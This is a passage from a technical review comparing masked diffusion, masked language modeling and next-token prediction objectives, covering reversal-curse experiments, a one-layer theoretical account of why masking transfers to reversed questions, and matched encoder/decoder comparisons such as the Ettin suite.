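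One proposed loss favors no order because it averages the losses for all D! orders of a text's D tokens. Computing this average directly is infeasible for texts of realistic length, but the masked diffusion loss is equal to it and easy to estimate.

### From random orders to random masking

The equivalence is easiest to see in a three-token text, such as "Tereshkova reached space" with each word as one token (T, R and S). The tokens have six possible orders, and each order requires three predictions.

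| Order | First prediction | Second prediction | Third prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, S | T from nothing | R from T | S from T and R |
| T, S, R | T from nothing | S from T | R from T and S |
| R, T, S | R from nothing | T from R | S from T and R |
| R, S, T | R from nothing | S from R | T from R and S |
| S, T, R | S from nothing | T from S | R from T and S |
| S, R, T | S from nothing | R from S | T from R and S |

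The loss for one order is the sum of −log p over its row, and the any-order loss is the average of these sums over the six rows. Each prediction from no words or from two words occurs in two rows, so its weight in the average is 2/6, or 1/3. Each prediction from one word occurs in one row, so its weight is 1/6.

We can regroup these 12 different predictions by what the model sees. If it sees nothing, it has to predict all three words. If it sees only "space", it has to predict "Tereshkova" and "reached". If it sees "reached space", it has to predict only "Tereshkova". Each group is a masked training example, in which the model restores the hidden words from the visible ones.

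Masking at a random rate also gives the predictions the right weights. Masked diffusion hides each word with probability t and multiplies the loss by 1/t. The weight of a prediction is then the probability of its particular pattern of hidden words, multiplied by 1/t and averaged over all rates:

- All three words hidden: ∫ (1/t) · t³ dt = 1/3
- Two particular words hidden: ∫ (1/t) · t²(1 − t) dt = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6
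- One particular word hidden: ∫ (1/t) · t(1 − t)² dt = 1/3

The integrals run from 0 to 1, and the results are exactly the weights from the table. The two losses are therefore the same.

For D tokens, Kitouni and colleagues reach this result in two steps. The loss for one order is a sum over D predictions, which equals D times the average prediction loss. Training can therefore pick one step k at random and multiply its loss by D. At that step, k − 1 tokens are visible and m = D − k + 1 are still hidden. Because the order is random, each of the m hidden tokens is equally likely to come next, so the loss on the next token can be replaced by the average loss over all of them. This gives

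L(x) = average of { (D/m) · Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ | the visible tokens) }, with i running over the m hidden tokens.

The number m is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to D. Since m/D is the hidden share of the text, the factor D/m serves the same purpose as 1/t. The argument requires the network's prediction to depend only on which tokens are visible, not on the order in which they became visible.

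*Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes its masked diffusion loss as a mixture of classical masked language modeling losses. A model trained at a fixed masking rate learns from one of these losses.

For reversed questions, the important difference is in how the objectives train the model to predict "Tereshkova". Next-token prediction scores only the first row of the table, where the model predicts her name without any context. The any-order loss also scores her name given "reached", given "space" and given both. In these examples the name still comes before the description, whereas a reversed question asks for it afterwards. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that the objective alone does not explain why learning to predict the name before the description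 should help the model predict it after.

The any-order loss also gives the model much more to learn. For a text of D tokens, it has D · 2ᴰ⁻¹ different predictions, while next-token prediction has D. That is 12 instead of 3 for a three-token text, and 192 instead of 6 for a six-token text.

### Retrieving keys from values

Kitouni and colleagues first tested the objectives on a task without natural language. The data were pairs of a key and a value, each a short sequence of tokens that no other key or value contained. Forward questions gave the key and asked for the value, and backward questions did the reverse. The models trained on all the pairs and some of the questions, then answered the rest.

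| Objective | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token prediction with token-reversed copies | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at a fixed rate of 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Masking at a random rate | 100% | 100% |

The reversed copies in the second row don't solve the task, even though they put the value before the key, because they also reverse the tokens within the key. The model learns to write keys from the last token to the first, but the answer requires them in the normal order. Reversing the text while keeping the tokens within each key and value in their normal order does solve the task. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) developed this approach for language models.

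The model with fixed-rate masking did equally badly in both directions, so its problem was a general failure to recall the pairs. One reason Kitouni and colleagues give is that a key or name can be longer than the part of the text that training hides. At a rate of 15%, training hides all of a four-token name only once in about 2,000 examples (0.15⁴). In the other examples, some of the name is visible, and the model can predict the rest from it with little need for the value. With a random rate, training hides the whole name in one example out of five.

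Raising the fixed rate is not enough. At 85%, training hides a four-token name completely about half the time, yet accuracy on the key-value task was only 27% forward and 28% backward. The second reason is that a fixed rate gives the model little practice with other amounts of context. To answer a question, the model has to start with the whole answer missing and fill in tokens until only one is missing. A model trained at 85% has rarely seen a complete question, and one trained at 15% has rarely had to start an answer with all of its tokens hidden.

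The length of the hidden text may also explain why BICO failed when descriptions came first. With 15% of tokens hidden, Llama would almost never have had to produce a dozen-token description from the name alone. Judging by the results with BICO and BERT-Large, fixed-rate masking works better for short names in models with extensive pretraining.

### Fictional biographies

In a more realistic test, the models learned biographies of 10,000 fictional people. They then had to give a person's birth date (forward) or use the birth date to give the person's full name (backward). Models trained with next-token prediction again scored 100% forward and 0% backward, with or without token-reversed copies. Models trained with random-rate masking scored 100% forward and 68% backward. Those trained with fixed-rate masking never scored above 8% forward.

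Kitouni and colleagues also trained a model that predicted the tokens in random orders. It scored 72% in the backward direction, close to the 68% for random masking, as expected if the two losses are equivalent.

The model trained with random-rate masking reached 100% on forward questions long before its backward accuracy began to catch up, and its backward accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps. If the experiment had stopped early, the objective would have appeared to make much less difference. The delay is consistent with the large number of predictions in the any-order loss, since only a few of them involve predicting the name from the birth date.

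### Relations that hold in only one direction

A model could pass the key-value test by assuming that any relation that holds from A to B also holds from B to A, which is wrong for relations such as "likes". To find out whether the models relied on this assumption, Kitouni and colleagues used chains of three entities, A → B → C. The models had to say what B points to (C) and what points to B (A). A model that treats the arrow as symmetric has no way to choose between A and C.

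One model trained with next-token prediction gave the entity on the wrong side in 44% of cases. Its training data included copies with the entities in reverse order, without markers to distinguish them from the originals. It answered 54% of forward questions and 53% of backward questions correctly. With markers around the reversed copies, accuracy rose to 100% in both directions. The model trained with random-rate masking also scored 100% in both directions, without markers.

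Fixed-rate masking gave erratic results in this test. The model scored 24% forward and 19% backward at a 15% masking rate, and 77% and 35% at a 40% rate. At 85%, it answered almost nothing correctly.

### Wikipedia passages

The advantage of random masking was much smaller on real text. Kitouni and colleagues wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. For a passage that mentions Agostino Magliani before Laurino, for example, the questions included "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and "Who was born in Laurino?" They trained four models on all the passages and 80% of the questions, then tested them on the remaining questions without the passages. Three of the models had about 100 million parameters and were trained from scratch, and the fourth was the pretrained Mistral 7B.

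| Model | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 14% | 4.3% |
| Fixed-rate masking | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Random-rate masking | 11% | 7.9% |
| Mistral 7B, next-token prediction | 21% | 5.2% |

The model trained with random-rate masking had the best backward score, but it still scored below 8% and did worse on forward questions than its next-token counterpart. Mistral did best on forward questions, but its backward accuracy was about the same as at the start of fine-tuning, so the passages apparently did little to help it answer backward questions.

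In a second version of the experiment, the training set could include a fact's forward question while the test set included its backward question, or vice versa. The model with random-rate masking now reached 66% forward and 46% backward, compared with 28% and 6.2% for next-token prediction. The masked model could learn a fact from a short question and answer and reverse it, but it had much more trouble extracting the fact from a passage. Kitouni and colleagues suspect that extracting facts from passages needs larger models.

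They conclude that the curse is an inherent failure of next-token prediction. That is too strong given Ma and colleagues' later results, but the experiments show that training on the same facts with different objectives can produce very different behavior.

The difference also appears in a task that does not require recalling facts. The model receives a small map in which several paths lead away from a starting point, and it must write out the path to a given destination. During next-token training, the model always sees the correct path up to the current step, so it can find most steps by looking up which point follows the last one. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and the model does not learn to do so. Next-token prediction reached 50% accuracy, no better than picking a path at random, while random-rate masking reached 100%.

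### How well the experiments controlled the architecture

Kitouni and colleagues' main experiments used GPT-2 or Mistral for next-token prediction, BERT for fixed-rate masking, and an encoder-decoder for random-rate masking. In an encoder-decoder, one part of the network processes the input and another produces the output. Differences between these networks are unlikely to explain the scores, because the results were consistent when every objective used the encoder-decoder.

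Although all the models used the same encoder-decoder architecture, those trained on next-token prediction used a causal attention mask, while the masked models attended in both directions. All models generated their answers from left to right, so the results do not come from different ways of sampling.

### Reversed poems at 8 billion parameters

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested an any-order objective on a much larger scale. The researchers trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens by masked diffusion. For the reversal test, they collected 496 pairs of adjacent lines from famous Chinese poems. The models were given one line and had to produce either the next or the previous one, without fine-tuning for the task.

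| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | 51.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |

LLaDA was clearly the worst at continuing the poems but the best at completing them backward. Its backward score was 88% of its forward score, compared with 50% for Qwen2.5 and 41% for GPT-4o.

The three models did not train on the same data, however. Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens, almost eight times as many as LLaDA, and also underwent reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues did train next-token models on LLaDA's data, but they used less computation than for the full LLaDA model and tested on six standard benchmarks instead of the poems. The two objectives gave similar overall results on those benchmarks, which is closer to what data-dominance predicts. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues,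 2026) has since introduced a successor to LLaDA.

Differences in data could explain part of the smaller gap. A model that knows fewer poems may know mainly the most famous ones, which should be the easiest to recall backward because other texts quote and discuss them in many ways. But this would not explain why LLaDA produced more of the previous lines than two models that knew the poems much better forward. The training objective more likely gave LLaDA an advantage, but measuring that advantage would require a next-token model trained on the same corpus.

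## Why masked training carries over to the reverse order

Masked training on the sentence "Power is Knowledge" sometimes hides the first word, so the model learns to fill "■ is Knowledge" with "Power". The reversed question is "Knowledge is ■", where the model has to produce the same word from the same evidence, but in an arrangement that never occurred in training. The masking objective alone does not guarantee that what the model learned will carry over. Jeon, Shin and colleagues, who use this example in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, attribute the carry-over to parameters that a transformer uses for both predictions.

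### A weight that ignores position

Their analysis covers masked diffusion in a transformer with a single attention layer. At a hidden position i, the model gives every word x in the vocabulary a score,

score(x) = Σₖ α(i, k) · Y(wₖ, x), with k running over all positions,

and converts the scores into probabilities. Here wₖ is the word at position k, and the attention weight α(i, k) is the share of its attention that position i gives to position k. Y(w, x) is the weight from w to x, meaning how strongly the presence of w supports the answer x. It is the same kind of table as in the one-layer analysis of next-token prediction by Zhu and colleagues, with one row for each input word. (Jeon and colleagues write the two indices in the opposite order.)

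With the positional encodings most current models use, Y does not depend on where a word stands in the sentence, while α does. In "■ is Knowledge", the word "Knowledge" adds α(1, 3) · Y(Knowledge, Power) to the score of "Power". In "Knowledge is ■", it adds α(3, 1) · Y(Knowledge, Power), which has a different attention weight but the same stored weight.

A gradient step on the forward blank, with learning rate η, adds η · α(1, 3) · (1 − p(Power)) to Y(Knowledge, Power) and subtracts η · α(1, 3) · p(x) from Y(Knowledge, x) for every other word x. "Knowledge" then supports "Power" more strongly and every other word less strongly, whether the blank is at the start or the end of the sentence. Next-token prediction on the same sentence instead raises the weight from "Power" to "Knowledge" and never changes the row used to answer the reversed question.

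Jeon and colleagues prove that this change lowers the loss on the reversed question. For a small step, the loss falls by about

η · α₁ · α₂ · [ (1 − p₁(Power)) · (1 − p₂(Power)) + Σ p₁(x) · p₂(x) ], with x running over all words except "Power".

Subscript 1 marks the attention weight on "Knowledge" and the probabilities for the forward blank, and subscript 2 marks those for the reverse blank. Every factor is positive, so the step must help.

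Suppose the vocabulary has four words and all weights start at zero, so each word has a probability of 25%. Let the attention weight on "Knowledge" be 0.6 in the forward sentence and 0.4 in the reverse one. One step with η = 1, applied only to the row for "Knowledge", adds 0.45 to the weight for "Power" and subtracts 0.15 from the other three. The probability of "Power" rises to 32.3% in the forward blank and 29.8% in the reverse blank. The reverse loss falls by 0.174, close to the 0.18 the formula gives.

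The proof covers only this row of the table. A real training step also changes the parameters that determine attention, and these changes could raise or lower the reverse loss. The proof also does not predict how many reversed questions the model will get right, since the other words in the sentence may support a competing answer. Jeon and colleagues show that the reverse probability approaches 1 in an idealized model with only one informative word, but the result requires the blank to keep attending to that word.

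### Finding the evidence from the other side

The stored weight is useful only if the blank attends to "Knowledge" when that word comes before the blank instead of after it. This depends on the positional encoding, which is how a transformer represents word order.

Most current language models use RoPE (rotary position embedding). Attention depends on how well a vector for the blank matches a vector for every other word. RoPE splits these vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance between the two words. Some pairs rotate fast and others very slowly. Moving the evidence to the other side of the blank reverses the direction of rotation, which can disrupt the match for the fast pairs but hardly affects the slow ones.

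Jeon and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the expected correlation between the forward and reverse attention scores. If the evidence is Δ positions away in both sentences, the bound is the average of cos(2Δθ) over all pairs, where θ is a pair's rotation speed. For the standard speeds, distances of up to 50 positions and three common vector sizes, the bound is at least 0.337.

The bound assumes conditions on how the vectors vary, which Jeon and colleagues do not claim hold in real models. When they examined nine trained one-layer models, one of the conditions failed for more than 40% of the pairs. The trained models' attention weights are more direct evidence. In reversed questions, the blank always attended most to the evidence token, with a median weight between 0.57 and 0.83, depending on sequence length.

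ALiBi (attention with linear biases) leaves the vectors unrotated and adds to the attention score a term that depends only on position. The forward and reverse scores then differ by a constant, so their correlation is exactly 1. Learned absolute embeddings, which BERT and GPT-2 use, work less well in this account. They add a vector for each position to the word's own vector, so the information retrieved from "Knowledge" to fill the blank depends on that word's position. A weight learned with "Knowledge" in third position may help little when the word comes first.

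### Training on one order only

To test the account, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on short sequences that contained a lowercase letter, its uppercase partner and zeros as filler. The lowercase letter always came before the uppercase one, so the training data included "dD0", "d0D" and "0dD", for example, but never "Dd0". They then tested whether the masked model could supply the lowercase letter when the uppercase one came before it.

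With sequences of 10 to 40 tokens, the masked model answered 34 to 56% of the reversed questions correctly and at least 97% of the questions in the training order. A next-token model learned the training order almost perfectly but scored 0% on the reverse at every length. No pair appeared in reverse order during training, so the masked model cannot have learned to reverse pairs from examples.

Jeon and colleagues then changed only the masked model's positional encoding:

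| Positional encoding | Training order, length 10 | Reverse order, length 10 | Training order, length 20 | Reverse order, length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 98.3% | 11.5% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The three models trained on the same sequences with the same loss and performed almost equally well in the training order, but in reverse their accuracy at length 10 ranged from 11.5% to 99.8%. The objective determines whether the model learns to predict "d" from "D" at all, but the positional encoding largely determines whether it can use that knowledge when the order changes. Positional encoding is part of the architecture, not the data or the objective. An experiment that measures an objective's effect in one architecture may therefore greatly overstate or understate its effect in another. This result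 is also evidence against Betker's claim that architecture does not matter.

Position encoding also affects the comparison between the objectives. The next-token model used absolute positions, following GPT-2, while the masked model used RoPE by default. The fairer comparison is probably with the masked model that used absolute positions. Its results of 11.5% and 27.8% are still well above zero, but the gap between the objectives is much smaller than in the headline figures.

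Jeon and colleagues caution that an encoding that helps with reversal, such as ALiBi, may do worse on tasks where word order matters, so the results do not show that ALiBi is the best choice in general.

### Signs of the mechanism in large models

The same researchers fine-tuned LLaDA and a second masked diffusion model, Dream (7 billion parameters), on statements about parents and children in one order only. Both models use RoPE. They looked for three signs that the one-layer account predicts, and found all of them in both models:

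- The attention scores for the evidence were positively correlated between forward and reverse questions.
- The gradients of the forward and reverse losses pointed in similar directions, when measured over all the parameters in training.
- The probability of the correct reverse answer rose during training, though in LLaDA it stayed below that of the forward answer.

After training from parent to child, LLaDA answered 48.3% of the reversed questions correctly and Dream 50.0%. After training in the other direction, they answered 43.7% and 54.0% correctly. The next-token models Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 never exceeded 3%, and Llama 3.1 reached 15.9% and 6.9% in the two directions. These next-token models also use RoPE, so RoPE does not produce reversal without a suitable training objective.

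The evidence for the mechanism is weaker here than in the one-layer tests. The names come from Berglund and colleagues' test on real celebrities, so the models may already have known some of the answers. Nobody has extended the proof to deep networks, which could also show all three signs for other reasons. Dream's signs were weaker and less uniform than LLaDA's. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this may be because Dream started out as a next-token model.

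### If training never hides the name

The one-layer account implies that a model cannot learn to answer "Power" to "Knowledge is ■" if training never hides "Power", because no step would raise the weight from "Knowledge" to "Power". Consistent with this, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that accuracy on reversed questions about the invented celebrities fell from 86.4% to 0% when masked training kept the names visible. Accuracy also fell to 0% on the two other datasets where they could run the test. With ordinary masked language modeling, it had been 100% on facts made of abstract symbols and 60.2% on comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

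In the opposite experiment, A and the relation symbol were hidden during training on sequences of the form A > B, but B never was. The model then scored 0% on completing "A > ■", even though the full sequence had appeared many times in training. The table of weights also predicts this failure, because learning to predict A from B does not raise the weight from A to B.

The two papers agree on which predictions training has to include, but they appear to disagree about what the model has stored once it succeeds.

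### One stored fact or two

A person who knows that Tereshkova was the first woman in space seems to know one fact, which they can recall from either her name or the description. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that transformers lack this ability because they represent the same concept inconsistently. Masked training might overcome the reversal curse by giving the model a single representation of each fact, or it might just teach the model a second association for the reverse order.

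Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a single representation of each fact in the activations at the position where the model gives its answer. They compared the activations for a question such as "A > ■" with those for its reverse, "B < ■". If the models used one representation of the fact for both questions, the activations should have been similar, but they were far apart in both the masked models and the next-token models trained on partly masked copies of the text.

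Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether a fixed transformation might still link the two directions, much as the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen". They subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original, then trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. Depending on the training objective, the classifier could not distinguish reversals either from changes to an unrelated fact or from changes to another fact about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, but note that a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link.

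This is more compatible with the one-layer account than it seems. In that account, "■ is Knowledge" and "Knowledge is ■" share a stored weight because both require predicting "Power" from "Knowledge". "Power is ■" depends on a different weight, from "Power" to "Knowledge". Coda-Forno and colleagues compared questions whose answers are different entities, and the one-layer model also uses a separate weight for each of those. Masked training can therefore leave a model with two one-way associations, each of which works in either word order.

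The papers do diverge on three other points:

- **Hiding only A.** By the one-layer account, practice at predicting A from B should be enough for reversal. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' test with abstract symbols, masked models succeeded reliably only if training hid both A and B, though not necessarily in the same example.
- **The relation.** The weight from B to A ignores the relation between them, so it should favor A even in the false statement "B > A". The trained models never gave A as the answer to "B > ■".
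- **Positional encoding.** BERT uses learned absolute positions, which did worst in the one-layer test, yet BERT-Large reversed most of the celebrity facts.

The second point is a weaker objection than it seems. In the dataset of symbols, every entity has a correct answer for every relation, and the model had trained on the correct completion of "B > ■". That completion could have ranked above A even if B also made A more likely. Measuring A's probability, not just whether A ranked first, would settle this.

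The training data may explain the third point. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained on many other facts in both directions, including 19,800 of the 20,000 facts about symbols and 40% of the nonsense comparisons. This gave the models a chance to learn how each relation reverses and to depend less on position, whereas Jeon and colleagues' letter sequences contained no reversed pairs. The reversed examples were not enough by themselves, because next-token models trained on them still scored near 0%. Coda-Forno and colleagues' high scores therefore reflect both the objective and the data.

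The comparison between objectives is also uneven. On the language datasets, BERT-Large was trained with masked language modeling, while Gemma-3, which is more than ten times as large, was trained on the partly masked copies. Any difference in how the two models store facts could come from their size, architecture or earlier training.

### Editing one direction of a fact

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, changed facts stored in LLaDA and Dream by editing a small set of weights so that each model would complete a statement about a subject with a new object. When they fitted the edit only to predict the object from the subject, the models usually gave the new object, but accuracy on reversed questions barely changed, going from 22.4% to 22.5% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 20.1% in Dream.

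Guo and colleagues then added a second edit, fitted to the same statement with the subject hidden and the new object visible. Accuracy on reversed questions rose to 42.0% in LLaDA and 73.0% in Dream. Fitting both edits to a wider range of masked versions of the statement raised accuracy to 63.2% in LLaDA and 83.6% in Dream.

This supports the view that the two directions are separate entries, since changing one did not change the other. It also fits the one-layer account, since the second edit taught the models to fill the equivalent of "■ is Knowledge", and they became better at questions that name the object and ask for the subject. However, editing a few chosen layers differs from ordinary training, which might spread a change more widely.

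Guo and colleagues traced how LLaDA recalls a fact by hiding parts of a statement and restoring individual activations to see which brought the answer back. The first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the representation of the visible entity, and the next eight layers use this mixture to look up the answer. In the one-layer model, "Knowledge" alone serves as the key to "Power", but in LLaDA the key also depends on how the relation is worded and whether the visible entity is the subject or the object. This could explain how a model can give A in response to "B < ■" but not "B > ■".

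Masked training often carries over only partly to the reverse order. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then on matching questions and answers. The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time and "Who is B's child?" 46.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 24.9% when the reversed question was worded "Whose parent is B?", but it was about as low (24.5%) for "Whose child is A?", which asks for the same person as the training question. Some of these models' apparent failures to reverse a fact may therefore be failures to recognize the relation in different words.

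## Masked and causal language models trained on the same text

People use language models to classify sentences, search documents, answer questions and write text. The training objective might matter much less for these tasks than for reversing isolated facts, which people rarely ask models to do. Testing this requires pairs of models trained on the same text with different objectives. Researchers usually call a model an encoder if it is trained by masked language modeling with a bidirectional attention mask, and a decoder if it is trained by next-token prediction with a causal mask. Most older comparisons used encoders and decoders that also differed in size, data and training recipe.

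### The Ettin pairs

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, avoided this problem with the Ettin suite, which has an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same number and width of layers, the same training recipe, and the same training data of web pages, code, scientific papers and books. Only the objective and the attention mask differ. The encoders had to restore 30% of the tokens for most of training and 15% in the final phase. Five of the pairs trained on 2 trillion tokens, but the largest pair saw only a third as many because the researchers lacked the computing time.

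A shared recipe could still suit one objective better than the other. Weller and colleagues therefore compared both kinds of model with outside models of similar size trained on open data, and both kinds matched or beat them.

They then compared the pairs on three measures. In MNLI, a test of inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the retrieval test, the model ranks passages by relevance to a search query. The generation score is an average over ten tasks, such as completing a passage or answering trivia questions, that the models were not fine-tuned for.

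| Parameters | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Retrieval, encoder | Retrieval, decoder | Generation, encoder | Generation, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

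Encoders led on natural language inference and retrieval at every size, and decoders led on generation. The training objective could outweigh a more than twofold difference in size. On MNLI, the 150-million-parameter encoder beat the 400-million-parameter decoder, 89.2 to 88.2. On generation, the 400-million-parameter decoder beat the 1-billion-parameter encoder.

Under the limit version of data-dominance, such gaps should close as models grow, but the generation gap widened from 1.3 points to 8.3. The MNLI gap shrank between the two largest sizes, but this is weak evidence of convergence because the encoders already scored above 90% and the largest pair had trained on much less text.

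Part of the generation gap may come from how encoders generate text. Weller and colleagues appended three masked tokens to the prompt, had the encoder fill in the first, and repeated the process, which puts encoders at a disadvantage when they have to compose an answer. At 400 million parameters, the encoder did slightly better than the decoder on multiple-choice science questions (35.6 to 33.6), but it answered only 6.4% of trivia questions correctly, compared with the decoder's 18.3%. The trivia score may understate how much trivia the encoder learned, because it had to generate those answers.

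### Which pronoun the models prefer

The Ettin pairs also differ in their pronoun preferences. Weller and colleagues gave them sentences about people in various occupations and recorded whether each model preferred a male, female or gender-neutral pronoun. Half of the sentences stereotypically call for a male pronoun and half for a female one. The encoders chose neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders did. Both kinds of model favored male pronouns over female ones, the decoders slightly more so, and larger models generally chose female pronouns more often than smaller ones.

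Weller and colleagues attribute the encoders' preference to the masked objective, since the training data were the same. No one could have predicted from the corpus alone which pronoun a model would prefer. However, the researchers also measured the two types of model differently. They had the encoders fill in a masked pronoun, but for the decoders they compared the probabilities of whole sentences, which also depend on the words after the pronoun. It is unclear how much this affected the results.

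In a harder version of the same benchmark, the model must work out whom the pronoun refers to. The 400-million-parameter encoder was right 70.3% of the time and the decoder 55.3%, not much better than guessing. When Weller and colleagues trained the encoder further on next-token prediction, its accuracy fell to 54.0%.

### Early and late in training

The Ettin results describe finished models, whereas Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also compared models during training. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, most of them on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, and showed every model the same samples in the same order. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets, with six learning rates and five random seeds for each.

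The table gives average scores for the causal and masked models with 610 million parameters. The masked model had to restore 40% of the tokens, and each training step covered about 2.4 million tokens.

| Training steps | Sentence classification, causal | Sentence classification, masked | Question answering, causal | Question answering, masked | Retrieval, causal | Retrieval, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
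| 2,000 | 73.6 | 68.2 | 26.9 | 17.0 | 47.8 | 30.6 |
| 5,000 | 78.6 | 72.5 | 34.3 | 27.9 | 65.2 | 54.5 |
| 10,000 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 38.6 | 38.3 | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| 40,000 | 83.5 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 57.9 | 76.1 | 79.3 |

The causal model learned faster at first, but the masked model overtook it on all three kinds of task. Stopping the experiment after 5,000 steps would have reversed the ranking. (Vicentino saw a similar early lead for next-token prediction over masked diffusion.) On a fourth kind of task, labelling names in a text, the causal model was still slightly ahead at 40,000 steps. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suspect that this task depends less on the wider context.

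The masked models' final lead in sentence classification grew with size, from 2.1 points at 210 million parameters to 5.6 at 1 billion. In retrieval, their lead was smallest in the largest models. In question answering at 1 billion parameters, the masked model scored 70.3 and the causal model 44.5, but this gap is mostly due to one dataset, on which the masked model scored 56.0% and the causal model 4.9%. On the better-known SQuAD questions, the masked model scored 79.9% and the causal model 70.5%.

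These gaps also depend on how much fine-tuning the models receive. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples each, and their 1-billion-parameter masked model beat its causal counterpart on MNLI by 12.5 points. The gap in the largest Ettin pair was only 1.9 points. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned those models for up to four passes through the MNLI training data, and had also pretrained them on far more text. A causal model can apparently make up much of the difference with enough labelled examples for fine-tuning.

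### More predictions or more context

Two differences between the objectives could explain this pattern. Next-token prediction scores more tokens in each text, while masking lets the model use the words on both sides of each masked token.

The causal model's early lead seems to come mostly from scoring more tokens per step. At a masking rate of 40%, 5,000 masked steps score as many tokens as 2,000 causal steps. At those two points in the table, the models are close in sentence classification (72.5 for the masked model and 73.6 for the causal one) and question answering (27.9 and 26.9), and the masked model is ahead in retrieval. This comparison uses only one pair of checkpoints, and the causal model had just finished warm-up, the phase in which the learning rate rises.

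Over 2 trillion training tokens, the Ettin encoders learned from roughly 0.6 trillion predictions and the decoders from nearly 2 trillion. The encoders still did better on inference and retrieval, so something other than the number of predictions must explain their advantage.

The more likely reason is the context available to each token. In "The early bird catches the worm", a decoder computes its representation of "bird" without access to "worm", while an encoder can use the whole sentence. In an inference test where the premise comes first, a decoder computes its representation of the premise without access to the claim being tested. The last token can draw on the whole input, but each earlier token's representation was computed only from the text up to that token.

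The Ettin pairs and the 38 models cannot show whether two-sided attention is enough by itself, because the attention mask always changed with the objective. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) included a masked objective with a causal mask in their comparison, *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They trained decoders with 4.8 billion parameters and encoder-decoders with 11 billion on 168 billion tokens. Their masked objective hid runs of about three tokens, which the model then wrote out in order.

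After training on text alone, the causal decoder with next-token prediction did best on tasks described in a prompt. But after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a large collection of tasks written as instructions, the best model was an encoder-decoder trained with the masked objective, which attends to its input in both directions. Training on the masked objective with causal attention gave some of the worst results. Giving a next-token model two-sided attention only during fine-tuning made no meaningful difference. In these experiments, the benefit required two-sided attention during training on the masked objective.

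### Switching objectives midway

If next-token prediction learns faster at first but masking ends up ahead, it makes sense to start with next-token prediction and finish with masking. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this, keeping the total number of steps constant. Using next-token prediction for about the first quarter of the steps and masking for the rest gave the best results overall. After 42,000 steps, this schedule beat masking alone by 0.9 points in sentence classification and 5.0 in question answering.

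The researchers also trained finished models on masking for another 22,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens. The model that started out causal scored 88.4 in sentence classification, and the masking-only model scored 87.5. The two were nearly equal in retrieval, and the masking-only model kept a 1-point lead in question answering.

Weller and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about switching. They trained each Ettin model on the other objective for another 50 billion tokens, or about a third of that for the largest pair. The 400-million-parameter decoder fell from 88.2 to 87.6 on MNLI, while the original encoder scored 91.3. The 1-billion encoder scored 52.2 on generation after next-token training, far below the original decoder's 59.0. But the switched 1-billion decoder came within 0.2 points of the encoder on retrieval, and the switched 68-million encoder did as well as the decoder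 on generation.

Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of training data. They argue that with only 100 billion tokens, a causal start helps because a model learns more from each text through next-token prediction, and that this advantage should disappear in a model trained on trillions of tokens. If so, the benefit should already shrink with longer training in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how much a causal start of about 25% raised scores over masking alone.

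| Total steps | Sentence classification | Labelling names | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +2.3 | +5.0 |
| 22,000 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| 42,000 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +5.0 | +0.3 |

Only the benefit for retrieval shrank, while the benefit for question answering doubled, although the question-answering scores vary a lot between runs. The longest of these runs is a twentieth as long as Ettin's, so the explanation may still be right at larger scales.

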